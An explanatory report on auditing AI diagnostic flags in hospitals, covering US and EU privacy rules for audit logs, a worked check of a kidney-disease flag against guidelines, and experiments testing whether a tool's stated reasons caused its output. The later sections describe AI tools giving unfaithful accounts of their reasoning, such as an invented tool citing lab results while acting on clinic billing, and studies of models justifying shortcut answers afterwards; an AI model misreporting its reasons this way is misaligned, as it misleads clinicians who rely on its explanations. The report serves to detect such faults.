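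A vendor that handles identifiable patient information for a hospital is a "business associate" and must sign a contract that limits what it may do with the information. The contract must also require the vendor to protect the information, report breaches and impose the same limits on subcontractors. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the information if feasible, so the hospital should export its logs before then. The vendor may use a log to find out why the hospital's flag failed, because that is a service to the hospital. Using the log to improve a product for other customers is harder to justify. De-identified data is safer for that purpose, but the vendor may de-identify patient records only if the contract allows it.

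HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals and vendors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. They must also give every user a unique identifier and regularly review the logs. The rule doesn't list the fields a log needs, so a hospital could comply without recording why the AI flagged a condition.

HIPAA requires hospitals to keep their HIPAA policies, and records of any actions it requires them to document, for six years, but the text does not clearly extend this to every log entry. HIPAA sets no retention period for medical records, which state law generally covers. Many hospitals nevertheless keep logs for six years. Insurers that sell private Medicare plans must keep their records for ten years, and a log that supports a diagnosis they were paid for should be kept as long.

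HHS has proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule that would require a compliance audit and written verification of vendors' technical safeguards at least once a year, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. HHS has moved its target date for finalizing the changes from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

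### Addiction treatment records and psychotherapy notes

A separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, protects records from federally assisted programs that treat substance use disorders. In a general hospital, it covers an identified addiction unit, or staff whose main job is addiction treatment, but not every note that mentions drugs. The opioid alert at the University of Wisconsin doesn't fall under Part 2 merely because it concerns opioids. But if the tool reads a note from a covered program, the restrictions also apply to any passage it copies into the log.

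HHS relaxed Part 2 in 2024, and programs had to comply by February 16, 2026. Patients can now give a single consent for all future treatment, payment and operations. A hospital that receives records under that consent may generally use and share them as HIPAA allows, including for an internal audit. But nobody may use them in legal proceedings against the patient without specific consent or a court order. Providers had to revise their privacy notices by the same date, according to Kaufman & Canoles' *Updated HIPAA Privacy Notices Required*.

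Without such consent, Part 2's audit provision allows a qualified auditor who agrees in writing to the restrictions to review records on the premises. To copy or remove them, the auditor must also commit to storing them securely and destroying them afterwards. These added conditions are a good reason for a log to point to a program's notes instead of reproducing them.

HIPAA protects psychotherapy notes even more strictly. These are a mental health professional's notes on what was said in counseling, kept apart from the rest of the record. They don't include diagnoses, prescriptions, test results, treatment plans or ordinary psychiatric notes in the main chart. A hospital needs the patient's written authorization to use psychotherapy notes for almost all purposes, including routine auditing and treatment by another clinician. The simplest solution is to prevent the flagging tool from reading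 them. Part 2 now gives similar protection to addiction counselors' separate notes.

Federal law no longer gives reproductive health records the special protection that a 2024 HHS rule introduced. A Texas federal court struck down most of that rule on June 18, 2025, according to HHS's *Regulatory Initiatives*. Some state laws are stricter than HIPAA, and an auditor has to follow those too.

### How European law differs

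The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers diagnosis, care and the management of health services by people bound to professional secrecy, who can include a hospital's auditors, though the details depend on national law. Unlike HIPAA's minimum necessary rule, the GDPR's duty to minimize data has no exception for treatment. The GDPR also sets no fixed retention period, so a hospital has to justify how long it keeps a log and must meet any legal minimum, such as the AI Act's six months.

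Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is based on health data, the article requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A sepsis flag falls outside the article if a clinician with the authority to reject it examines the evidence and decides what to do. Software that moved patients down a waiting list without human review could fall within it.

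Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even when a clinician clicks to approve each flag. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A hospital whose nurses must in practice follow a risk score could face the same argument. The audit log supplies some of the evidence. If staff accept nearly every flag within two seconds and never open the supporting passages, it is hard to argue that they decide for themselves. A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence, since the flags may be right.

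People subject to such decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It could be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

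A hospital might give that kind of explanation for a flag by saying that no alert would have appeared if the patient's temperature had been 37°C. It can only say this reliably if it has kept the inputs and the software version. The ruling does not give patients the same right when a clinician has made the decision, though hospitals may choose to explain those flags the same way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so hospitals should check the current text before relying on these distinctions.

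### Keeping enough text without copying the whole record

A complete log can grow quickly. While a patient's score stays in the middle band, the San Diego sepsis alert can retrieve up to 250 chunks of notes every hour, many of them duplicates. A full copy would amount to a second medical record, with the same family histories and confidential disclosures but possibly weaker protection. A log that recorded only "score 0.62, sepsis ranked fifth, alert sent" would expose much less, but nobody could use it to find out why the model had answered yes to "low urine output".

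The best way to reduce copying is to store pointers. For each passage, the log keeps the note's number and version and the position of the text, and an auditor with permission retrieves the words from the EHR. MedLog supports this for inputs and outputs. Pointers fail if the EHR overwrites old versions of notes or if the hospital moves to another EHR without preserving the note numbers. A digital fingerprint of the text, stored with the pointer, can show that a note has changed but can't recover the old wording. A hospital should therefore test whether it can retrieve an old version of a note before it relies on pointers. It can also copy the few evidence passages that appeared on the screen and use pointers for the rest.

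Even a log without notes is sensitive. "Opioid misuse flag, accepted" next to a patient's name reveals a great deal, so the hospital has to control access as well. With staged access, an auditor first sees only the type of flag, the version, the user's action and the time. If a flag looks doubtful, the auditor opens the evidence passages, and opens the full chart only if those don't settle it. This protects most patients' privacy, but an auditor who stops too early can miss contrary evidence elsewhere in the chart. Reviewing a random sample of full charts would show how often that happens.

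Role limits determine which logged stages each person can open. A vendor's engineer, for example, may need the prompt and the intermediate results but not the patient's name. These limits are easy to apply to structured fields but much less effective when free text contains the name.

The hospital replaces the names of patients and clinicians in the log with codes and keeps the key separately, so an auditor can follow one patient across several flags without knowing who it is. Under the GDPR, the data remains personal for the hospital because it holds the key. In *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling on the parallel rules for EU institutions, the Court of Justice accepted that such data may not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. However, a detailed account of an unusual illness could still identify the patient.

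De-identification tries to remove identifying details from the text. HIPAA allows two methods. The hospital can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, record numbers and all dates more precise than the year, provided it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify the patient. Or a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. Removing dates makes the kidney rule hard to audit, because the rule depends on a 48-hour period. Replacing dates with the number of hours between events would preserve the timing the auditor needs.

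Software is imperfect at finding identifiers in notes. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) measured several methods on notes about children with cancer:

| Method | Identifiers found | Removals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns, such as the format of a phone number | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| General name-recognition software plus patterns | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| OpenMed PII, a specialized tool | 80.1% | 69.4% |
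| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model | 96.0% | 88.3% |

Another language model, DeepSeek V3.2, found 98.3% of identifiers but wrongly removed 2,264 pieces of text, compared with 679 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wrong removals are a serious problem for an audit because they can delete the words an auditor needs to check a flag. The general name-recognition software, for example, mistook drugs, diagnoses and parts of the body for identifiers.

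Software that has a 96% chance of finding each identifier, independently of the others, removes all of them from only about 66% (0.96¹⁰) of notes that contain ten. The true results may also be worse than the measured ones because, as the study's title indicates, the reference answers missed some identifiers too. Newer models may do better. For now, software alone does not make notes safe to publish, but it can reduce what an engineer sees under a contract that also forbids trying to identify patients. Short passages expose less than whole notes because they contain fewer identifiers.

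Hospitals can also limit how long they keep the details. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full records during trials and after major updates, then detailed records for a sample or for risky cases, with summaries kept for longer. But a hospital may delete the details before anyone discovers an error. If a flag led to a diagnosis or a bill, it makes sense to keep the evidence for as long as the hospital keeps that entry. Hospitals can usually delete the evidence sooner for flags that nobody acted on, once they have checked a sample of those flags for missed conditions.

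### Whether patients can obtain a flag and its log

HIPAA gives patients a right to copies of their "designated record set", which includes their medical and billing records and any other records used, even in part, to make decisions about them. That covers a flag that a clinician relied on, and arguably one that a clinician considered and rejected, because it was part of the decision.

Patients have a weaker claim to the rest of the log. Under HHS guidance, the record set may exclude quality-assessment records that nobody uses to make decisions about individuals, and the technical details of a run could fall into that group. The evidence passages come from the patient's own chart, so the patient can generally get those. MedLog can stay separate from the legal medical record, but the right of access depends on how the hospital uses the information, not on where it stores it. That right does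 not cover psychotherapy notes, and HIPAA gives patients no general right to a list of the staff who opened their records.

HHS published a new Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026, and GAO gives its effective date as January 19, 2027. Hospitals and insurers then have 180 days to comply, until mid-July 2027. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that from that point they must answer a patient's access request within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one possible extension of up to 30 days. The rule also defines an electronic health record broadly enough to include records that clinicians and staff consult. A hospital that keeps flags only in a vendor's system should make sure it can retrieve them in time.

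In Europe, the GDPR lets patients request their personal data even if no automated decision was made. A flag about an identifiable patient is personal data, whether it is right or wrong. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a bank's access logs, the Court of Justice held that people can learn when and why someone consulted their data. They can learn the names of the employees who did so only if they need them to exercise their own rights, and the employees' rights must also be taken into account. The European Health Data Space regulation of 2025 will let patients see which provider looked at which data and when, for records that professionals open through its access services. Those rights begin to apply in March 2029.

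### Access by purpose

Whether the rules let someone open a log entry depends on their purpose, so a hospital should record the purpose each time someone opens the log. The boundary between audit and research needs particular care because, under HIPAA, a quality study counts as health care operations only if its main aim is not to produce generalizable knowledge.

| Purpose | What the person may see in the US | Restricted records | Main difference in Europe |
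|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The flag, its evidence and as much of the chart as the clinician's role allows, which can be all of it | Part 2 records generally need consent except in an emergency; psychotherapy notes need authorization unless their author is using them | The duty to minimize data applies to treatment too |
| Internal audit | The log fields and passages the audit needs, with full charts where the hospital can justify them | Part 2 records under a treatment, payment and operations consent or the audit provision; no psychotherapy notes without authorization | The hospital needs a legal basis for the audit, and auditors must be bound to secrecy |
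| Vendor debugging | The technical record and the least patient text that will reproduce the fault, under a business associate contract | Part 2 records only with suitable consent or a service agreement that meets Part 2; no psychotherapy notes without authorization | The vendor needs a data processing contract, and sending data outside the EU requires further safeguards |
| Research | De-identified data; data with dates but without names, under a data use agreement; or identifiable data with the patient's authorization or a review board's waiver | Part 2 has its own research conditions; psychotherapy notes need authorization | Pseudonymized data usually remains personal, and national law often adds conditions |

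## Checking one flag against the record and the guideline

A clinician with access to the chart can check most flags without the audit log. The check has seven steps, shown here with an invented case. In early October, a family doctor receives a flag from a tool that a 62-year-old man may have stage 3 chronic kidney disease (CKD), a lasting loss of kidney function. The flag lists two estimated glomerular filtration rates (eGFRs), 54 mL/min/1.73 m² on March 3 and 57 on May 12. An eGFR indicates how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size.

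### 1. Restate the flag as a testable claim

The flag combines the claim that the patient has CKD with the claim that the disease is now at stage 3. The doctor writes them down separately because the first can be true without the second. The doctor also drops the words "may have" because no test result could contradict them.

Separating claims helps most when a sentence includes a cause. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) split hospital summaries into 13,290 statements, which physicians compared with the patients' notes. According to one AI-written statement, a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The tube was actually for a procedure, so anyone who searched the chart only for the tube would have accepted a false statement. Physicians also agreed more often about single facts than about whole sentences (88.5% versus 84.7% for the AI-written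 summaries).

### 2. Open each evidence passage at its source

The doctor opens both results in the laboratory section of the chart instead of relying on the tool's copy. Both are final, and the laboratory calculated them from creatinine values of 1.45 mg/dL in March and 1.40 mg/dL in May.

Some tools make this step easy. Duke's Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record, links every claim to the note or value behind it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a manual review of 187 Scout claims found no fabricated content. The true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 1.6% (3 ÷ 187, the usual upper limit when a sample contains no cases), and the study comes from the institute that built Scout.

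A passage that is really in the record can still be poor evidence because of its status. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatientFlowSynth* that an order for a drug does not show that the patient received it, and that a result marked "entered in error" is not a negative result. The passage's presence in the record also does not show that the tool used it to produce the flag; that requires a different kind of test.

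### 3. Check the patient, date, author and negation

Staff sometimes file a scanned letter or laboratory report in the wrong patient's chart, so its values may be accurate but belong to someone else. The doctor should check the name and date of birth on the document itself, especially if a result differs sharply from those around it.

Copied text can make an old result look recent. Suppose a note from June 15 contains "eGFR 54", copied from a March result. Software that mistook the date of the note for the date of the test would count a third low result and conclude that kidney function had been low for 104 days, long enough for CKD. The doctor avoids this error by using the date the laboratory collected the sample.

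Timing errors are common in AI output too. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a study of software that builds timelines from mental health records, reviewers found timing errors in 50 of 52 notes. The software had wrongly assigned 175 older facts to the current admission, most of them drugs the patient was already taking. A language model that checked the timelines missed 169 of these errors.

An illness from years ago can look current if it is still on the problem list. In *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care*, Nair, Bekker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 103 studies and report that problem lists omit 30% to 50% of relevant chronic conditions, and that some entries are outdated or duplicated. In one study of a pediatric trauma service, staff seldom marked problems as resolved. Another study found relatives' illnesses on the list. The doctor therefore can't determine whether the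 patient has CKD from the problem list alone.

How much a passage counts as evidence also depends on who wrote it and why. "Rule out CKD" on a test order is a reason for testing, written before the result was known, but a program that only searches for the disease's name would count it as a diagnosis. A kidney specialist's conclusion after testing is much stronger evidence. If another AI tool drafted the passage, the doctor needs to find the facts the tool drew on.

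"Mother on dialysis for CKD" is about a relative, and some language models handle such statements badly. Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, tested five models on cardiology notes. The models' balanced accuracy in identifying a family history of diabetes, high blood pressure and similar conditions ranged from 0.56 to 0.96. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a model gets right, so guessing scores 0.5.

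Negation can be ambiguous. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* gives the example "Diarrhea, nausea negative", which may or may not mean the patient had diarrhea. A clear negation can also be wrong. Jesus and colleagues describe a note that contained "denies diabetes", although the patient took metformin, a diabetes drug, and had a long-term blood sugar result consistent with diabetes. Two of the five models classified the patient as not diabetic, while the other three took account of the drug and the test.

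In the kidney case, both results belong to the patient and have reliable collection dates.

### 4. Find the guideline and its version

The doctor needs the 2024 kidney disease guideline from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), an international body. It replaced the 2012 edition, and KDIGO still calls it the global standard. KDIGO is now updating only the chapter on slowing the disease and managing its complications, so the diagnostic criteria remain current.

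Opening the guideline itself is worthwhile, even if the tool quotes it. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 AI-written claims about heart guidelines that had already passed an automated check. Five were wrong, all through small changes. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another overstated the strength of a recommendation. The sample included extra disputed claims, so the study's estimated error rate for all accepted claims is lower, at 3.2%. If the tool misquoted the kidney guideline in a similarly small way, such as writing two months instead of three, the two cited results would seem to cover a long enough period.

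A superseded method can also change the result without any change in the threshold. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the 2021 equation for eGFR is:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

The May creatinine of 1.40 and an age of 62 give an eGFR of 57. The 2009 equation would have given 53, or 62 if the patient was Black, because it adjusted for race. KDIGO now advises against using race in the calculation. A tool that still used the old equation could put the same blood sample above the threshold of 60.

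### 5. Test each criterion

KDIGO (2024) defines CKD as an abnormality of kidney structure or function that lasts at least three months and has implications for health. Either of these can be the abnormality:

- An eGFR below 60.
- A marker of kidney damage, such as a urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio (ACR) of at least 30 mg/g, persistent blood in the urine, structural abnormalities on a scan, or a kidney transplant. Albumin is a protein that damaged kidneys leak into urine.

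Stage 3 covers eGFR values from 30 to 59, which KDIGO divides into G3a (45 to 59) and G3b (30 to 44). A value from 60 to 89 is stage G2 and counts as CKD only with evidence of kidney damage.

Both cited results are in the G3a range, but they are only 70 days apart. KDIGO specifies more than 90 days, a limit it calls arbitrary, to separate chronic disease from acute conditions that may resolve. The cited evidence is consistent with either CKD or recovery from a temporary problem.

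KDIGO's *Summary of recommendation statements and practice points* (2024) accepts other proof that kidney disease is chronic besides a second eGFR after three months, including earlier results, a scan that shows shrunken kidneys, a biopsy, or a medical history that includes a likely cause. Clinicians may also infer that the disease is chronic from the clinical context, and may consider treatment before confirmation if CKD is likely. If this patient had diabetes and no recent acute illness, a doctor who started treatment in May could have been following the guideline. An auditor who only counted days would wrongly mark that decision as an error.

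### 6. Search for contrary and missing data

The doctor opens the full list of kidney results, including any from outside laboratories, and finds an eGFR of 68 on September 20 that the tool did not cite. The doctor also looks for urine tests, kidney scans and notes from around March 3 that might mention dehydration or a new drug. The doctor finds no urine albumin test and no other marker of kidney damage.

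This step is necessary because AI tools leave out relevant facts much more often than they invent them. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on questions about real patients' charts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, missed an average of 22% of the facts in the reference answers. But in a sample of answers from the various models, 99.2% of the stated facts were faithful to the record.

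AI-written summaries can also omit important information. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and both confirmed at least one clinically important omission in 24 of them. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of ward-round records for poisoned patients, GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions per record and physicians averaged 0.68, though their rates of fabrication were similar. A list of evidence can therefore give a false picture because of what it omits, even if every item on it is accurate.

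The doctor can conclude that no urine albumin test was done only if the search was complete. The result could be in a scanned letter, at another hospital, or outside the dates on the screen. Even after a complete search, the lack of a test doesn't show that the patient's albumin is normal.

### 7. Record a verdict

The doctor chooses one of three verdicts:

- Supported: the record meets every criterion, and nothing in it seriously contradicts the claim.
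- Unsupported: the record has the data to test a necessary criterion and does not meet it.
- Undetermined: the data are missing, unreadable or contradictory, so the claim could be true or false.

| Criterion for stage 3 CKD | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR below 60 | 54 on March 3 and 57 on May 12 | Met on both dates |
| Abnormality for more than 90 days | Low results 70 days apart, and nothing more until September 20 | Not shown |
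| Current eGFR from 30 to 59 | 68 on September 20 | Not met |

The flag is unsupported. The patient's eGFR may have stayed low after May 12, but no result shows this, and the latest one, 68, is above the range for stage 3. The missing urine test doesn't change the verdict, because a high albumin result could help establish CKD, but only at stage G2 with that eGFR. The record doesn't establish whether the patient has CKD at any stage, so the doctor has a good reason to order the test.

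A useful file entry would read, "Stage 3 CKD unsupported. eGFR 54 and 57 over 70 days, then 68. No urine ACR on file; ordered. KDIGO 2024." Another clinician can check every part of it. An unsupported or undetermined flag does not justify adding the diagnosis to the record, and a supported flag may still have to meet separate rules for coding and payment.

Further results could change the verdict:

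| Further result | Verdict on stage 3 CKD |
|---|---|
| The laboratory withdraws the September result because the sample came from another patient | Undetermined, because the remaining results cover only 70 days |
| Another hospital has an eGFR of 56 from January 8 | Undetermined, because the low results now span 124 days but the 68 conflicts with them |
| A new eGFR is 55 on October 12 | Undetermined until a repeat test more than 90 days later |
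| eGFR is 55 on October 12 and 54 on January 20, with no normal result in between | Supported, at stage G3a |
| Urine ACR is 80 mg/g in October and again in late January, with eGFR still near 68 | Unsupported, but the patient has CKD at stage G2 |

The eGFR of 68 could also be misleading. Creatinine depends on muscle mass and diet as well as kidney function, and KDIGO advises clinicians to consider measurement error before they interpret a change in eGFR. If the patient has lost a lot of muscle, for example, the result may overstate how well his kidneys are working. KDIGO recommends combining creatinine with cystatin C, another substance in the blood, where the test is available. A combined eGFR of 52 would be a reason to doubt the September result.

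Careful reviewers can disagree about verdicts. In Chung and colleagues' study, three physicians judged single-fact statements from AI-written summaries. Among the statements that at least one physician judged "not supported", agreement was only 34.0%. The figure is low partly because it excludes every statement that all three considered supported. Still, it makes sense to record the reason for a negative verdict and get a second opinion on difficult cases.

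Language models cannot yet reliably replace that second opinion. Cuturrufo and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to judge claims against simulated patient charts. It got the verdict, the citations and the search all correct in 40.7% of tasks, or 51.3% once the instructions explained how the record format marks a completed visit. The scoring was strict, and one extra citation counted as a failure. But where the correct verdict was "insufficient evidence", the model's agreement fell from 49.2% to 29.3% with the better instructions. A model can reach that verdict by luck when its search misses the relevant records.

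### How accurately language models extract diagnoses

A tool's error rate depends heavily on the condition and the question asked, so a hospital can't take it from a published average. In the broadest recent comparison, *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models on finding 29 conditions in 380 notes from two US hospitals. The four commercial models found 60.9% to 66.7% of the diagnoses present, and 78.5% to 83.1% of the diagnoses they reported were correct. They did much better on high blood pressure than on drug abuse.

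Those models, versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, are now old, and newer ones may do better. Their instructions did not include separating current from past illnesses, which probably reduced their accuracy somewhat. A medical student and a first-year radiology resident supplied the reference answers under supervision, so some of the model answers counted as errors may have been correct.

Models can do much better on specific questions about one disease. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% correctly, and 2.9% of its answers contained clinically significant errors. In a few cases, rewording the question turned a correct answer into a clinically significant error. The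 models' accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% on whether a patient had received treatment before surgery.

Doctors should be especially suspicious of diagnoses that a model infers from symptoms alone. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a reviewer checked 186 such diagnoses and reversed 118 (63%). If the evidence passages behind a flag describe only symptoms, the doctor should look for a test result or a clinician's diagnosis before accepting the flag.

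The human record also contains errors. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, models and people disagreed about patients' illness scores in roughly a quarter of records, and the model was right in about a third of those disagreements. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a study in radiation oncology, reviewers found errors in about 7.5% of the data from routine care. When a flag contradicts the chart, the doctor should check both against the original result.

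### When the tool shows no evidence passage

If the flag has no evidence passage, the doctor has to check for the condition from scratch. The flag is then a reason to look, and the doctor should not count it as a finding or cite it as support for a diagnosis.

The check starts with the guideline. For CKD, the doctor writes down the criteria, then looks up every eGFR, urine albumin test and kidney scan. In the invented case this would lead to the same verdict, because everything the tool cited was also in the laboratory list. Writing down the criteria first is important because a doctor who only searches for something that fits the flag will find the March eGFR of 54 and may stop there.

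If the necessary data are missing, the verdict is undetermined, and the doctor decides whether the patient's condition justifies a test. Some flags, such as a score for the risk of rapid decline, don't name a disease and so have no diagnostic criteria to check. For these, the doctor has to assess the patient directly. If a flag is urgent, such as a sepsis warning, a clinician should examine the patient first, with or without evidence in the record, and finish checking the record afterwards.

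## Testing whether the stated reason produced the flag

Suppose the patient with the unsupported kidney flag has two more blood tests, with an eGFR of 55 on October 12 and 54 on January 20. These results support stage 3 CKD, and the tool flags him again, citing both. The flag is correct, and the cited results are in his chart. But the tool may have flagged him for a different reason, such as a bill from the hospital's kidney clinic, most of whose patients in the training data had CKD.

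His diagnosis still holds because it rests on the blood tests, but the software could make mistakes with other patients. It could falsely flag someone who visits the kidney clinic about a kidney stone and miss someone with the same two results as him who sees only a family doctor. A faithful explanation states what caused the software's output, so here it would include the clinic and reveal the problem.

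*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the software retrieved the passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage causally influenced the statement. An auditor can check retrieval in the log and support in the chart, but testing influence requires an experiment on the software.

### How software produces its explanations

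Explanations for risk scores usually list the values that raised or lowered the score most. In a simple model that adds up weighted values, these contributions are exact, and anyone who has the weights can recalculate them. For more complex models, developers often use LIME or SHAP. LIME varies the patient's data slightly and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. SHAP estimates how much each value changes the score, averaged over every order in which the values could be added. Suppose a score is 10 with no information, 40 with only the low eGFR, 30 with only the kidney clinic and 50 with both. The eGFR adds 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 25. The clinic's share is 15.

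Such a list could reveal that the clinic mattered. It can't show whether a factor is medically relevant, and it may split importance among values that carry the same information, such as creatinine and eGFR. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, also points out that LIME only approximates the original model and may misrepresent how that model works.

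Tools based on language models often retrieve passages before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The log can show that the model received a passage but not that it used it, because the model may have relied on another passage or on general knowledge from its training.

Other tools write the answer first and then search for text that supports it. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, since the search has no influence on the answer. The cited text can still be good evidence for the answer. A hospital can ask the developer which step runs first.

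A language model can also write out its reasoning step by step in a chain of thought. These steps can influence the answer because the model continues from its own text, but they may omit what mattered most. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that in a faithful chain each step makes a difference, the conclusion depends on the steps, and no critical cause is missing. The paper also looks for sound logic, although a faithful account of bad reasoning would include its mistakes.

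Some developers use "faithful" in a different sense. In *EviGen* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical rationales, the faithfulness score measures whether quotations match the patient's notes. A tool could score perfectly on this measure even if every quotation was irrelevant to its output, so a hospital should ask how the developer measured faithfulness.

### Four tests on a copy of the record

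The auditor needs a test system running the software version that produced the flag, and a copy of the record so that no edit reaches the real chart.

1. **Repeat the identical input.** Run the software 20 times, count the flags and compare the stated reasons. The other tests need this count as a baseline.
2. **Remove the cited passage.** Delete it, change nothing else, and run the software another 20 times. If the passage drove the flag, the flag should appear much less often. As a control, delete an uncited passage of similar length.
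3. **Change one value across a guideline threshold.** Raise the January eGFR from 54 to 63, and lower the creatinine from 1.46 to 1.28 mg/dL so that the two still agree. The latest result is now outside stage 3. Then change the eGFR by the same amount in the other direction, to 45, which is still in stage 3.
4. **Add or change an irrelevant detail.** Replace the billing clinic, which is not a criterion for CKD. Also add the kidney clinic to the record of a patient with normal kidney tests.

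These invented results are for two tools that both flag the patient and cite the same two blood tests:

| Change to the copied record | Tool A: flags in 20 runs | Tool B: flags in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 19 |
| Remove an uncited blood count | 20 | 19 |
| Remove the two cited results from the laboratory list | 17 | 19 |
| Remove every copy of those results, including in notes, and the matching creatinine values | 1 | 18 |
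| Raise the January eGFR from 54 to 63 everywhere | 0 | 19 |
| Lower the January eGFR from 54 to 45 everywhere | 20 | 19 |
| Change the billing clinic from kidney clinic to family practice | 20 | 4 |
| Add the kidney clinic to the record of a patient with normal kidney tests | 0 | 16 |

The tools look almost equally unfaithful after the first removal of the cited results because Tool A can still read "eGFR 55, now 54" in a progress note. Once the auditor removes every copy, Tool A's flags fall by 95 percentage points (from 20/20 to 1/20) and Tool B's by only 5. Tool A also responds to the threshold and not to the clinic, so its stated reason is credible. Tool B correctly flagged this patient because of where he went for care, and it will wrongly flag healthy people who go there.

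Real results are often less clear. If Tool A's flags had fallen from 20 to 11, the cited results would be only part of the reason. Small differences may be due to chance. Even a flag that appears in all 20 runs isn't proven stable, because a flag that appears 90% of the time has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of appearing in all 20.

A risk score may rise gradually as kidney function falls, with no jump at an eGFR of 60. The eGFR can still have driven the flag, but the explanation "eGFR below 60" would be inaccurate. If the clinic does help predict CKD, the developer may have a reason to use it, but the explanation should include it.

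### What can mislead the auditor

Removing evidence from a record can affect a model strongly even when the flag doesn't change. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, measured how strongly models preferred one diagnosis over the next. In one case they removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. One model's preference for that diagnosis fell sharply, but the model still ranked it first, while another model changed its answer. The auditor should therefore compare the scores as well as the flags, if the software provides them.

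Removing one item at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of items. Liao and colleagues' reviewers found 11 combinations of findings that influenced a diagnosis without a valid medical reason. One involved "no recent travel", which increased support for allergic sinusitis. Tests of single items found none of the 11, and tests of pairs found four. The researchers had drawn the 11 from an analysis of combinations of up to three findings, so that analysis was certain to include them all. For the kidney flag, the auditor should remove the two eGFRs separately and then together.

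Sometimes a flag remains after a cited result is removed because the record contains other sufficient evidence. If the record also included a third low eGFR from December, removing either cited result would still leave good grounds for the flag. The tool's explanation would then be incomplete, which is a less serious fault than Tool B's.

The edit itself can also affect the software's output. Deleting "no chest pain" removes information but does not record that the patient has chest pain. Deleting all kidney tests leaves a gap in the record, and some software reacts to missing data. The text should stay in the same order, because *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reports that reordering the evidence alone can change a language model's diagnosis.

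### How often stated reasons fail such tests

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a removal test on six language models with 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model listed the clinical concepts it cited as reasons for its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. In one question about a newborn, deleting the heart defect changed a model's answer, but deleting the facial abnormalities, which the model had also cited, did not.

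The study found that cited concepts mattered less often when the answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But models also changed some answers when the question stayed the same, and the score does not subtract these chance changes. Chance changes are likely to be more common on questions that are hard for the model, so they could explain part of the difference. Correct answers may also stay the same after a deletion because the rest of the case still supports them.

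In the repeat test, the models usually gave the same answer to an identical question, but two runs shared, on average, only about 3% to 14% of their cited concepts. Different wordings of the same concept may have lowered the figure. Even so, a clinician who sees one list of reasons should not assume the next run would produce the same list.

Commercial models did no better in a smaller study. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 exam questions. Removing one step of the stated reasoning changed the answer only about 10% of the time. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that this test was small and used only multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a long patient record.

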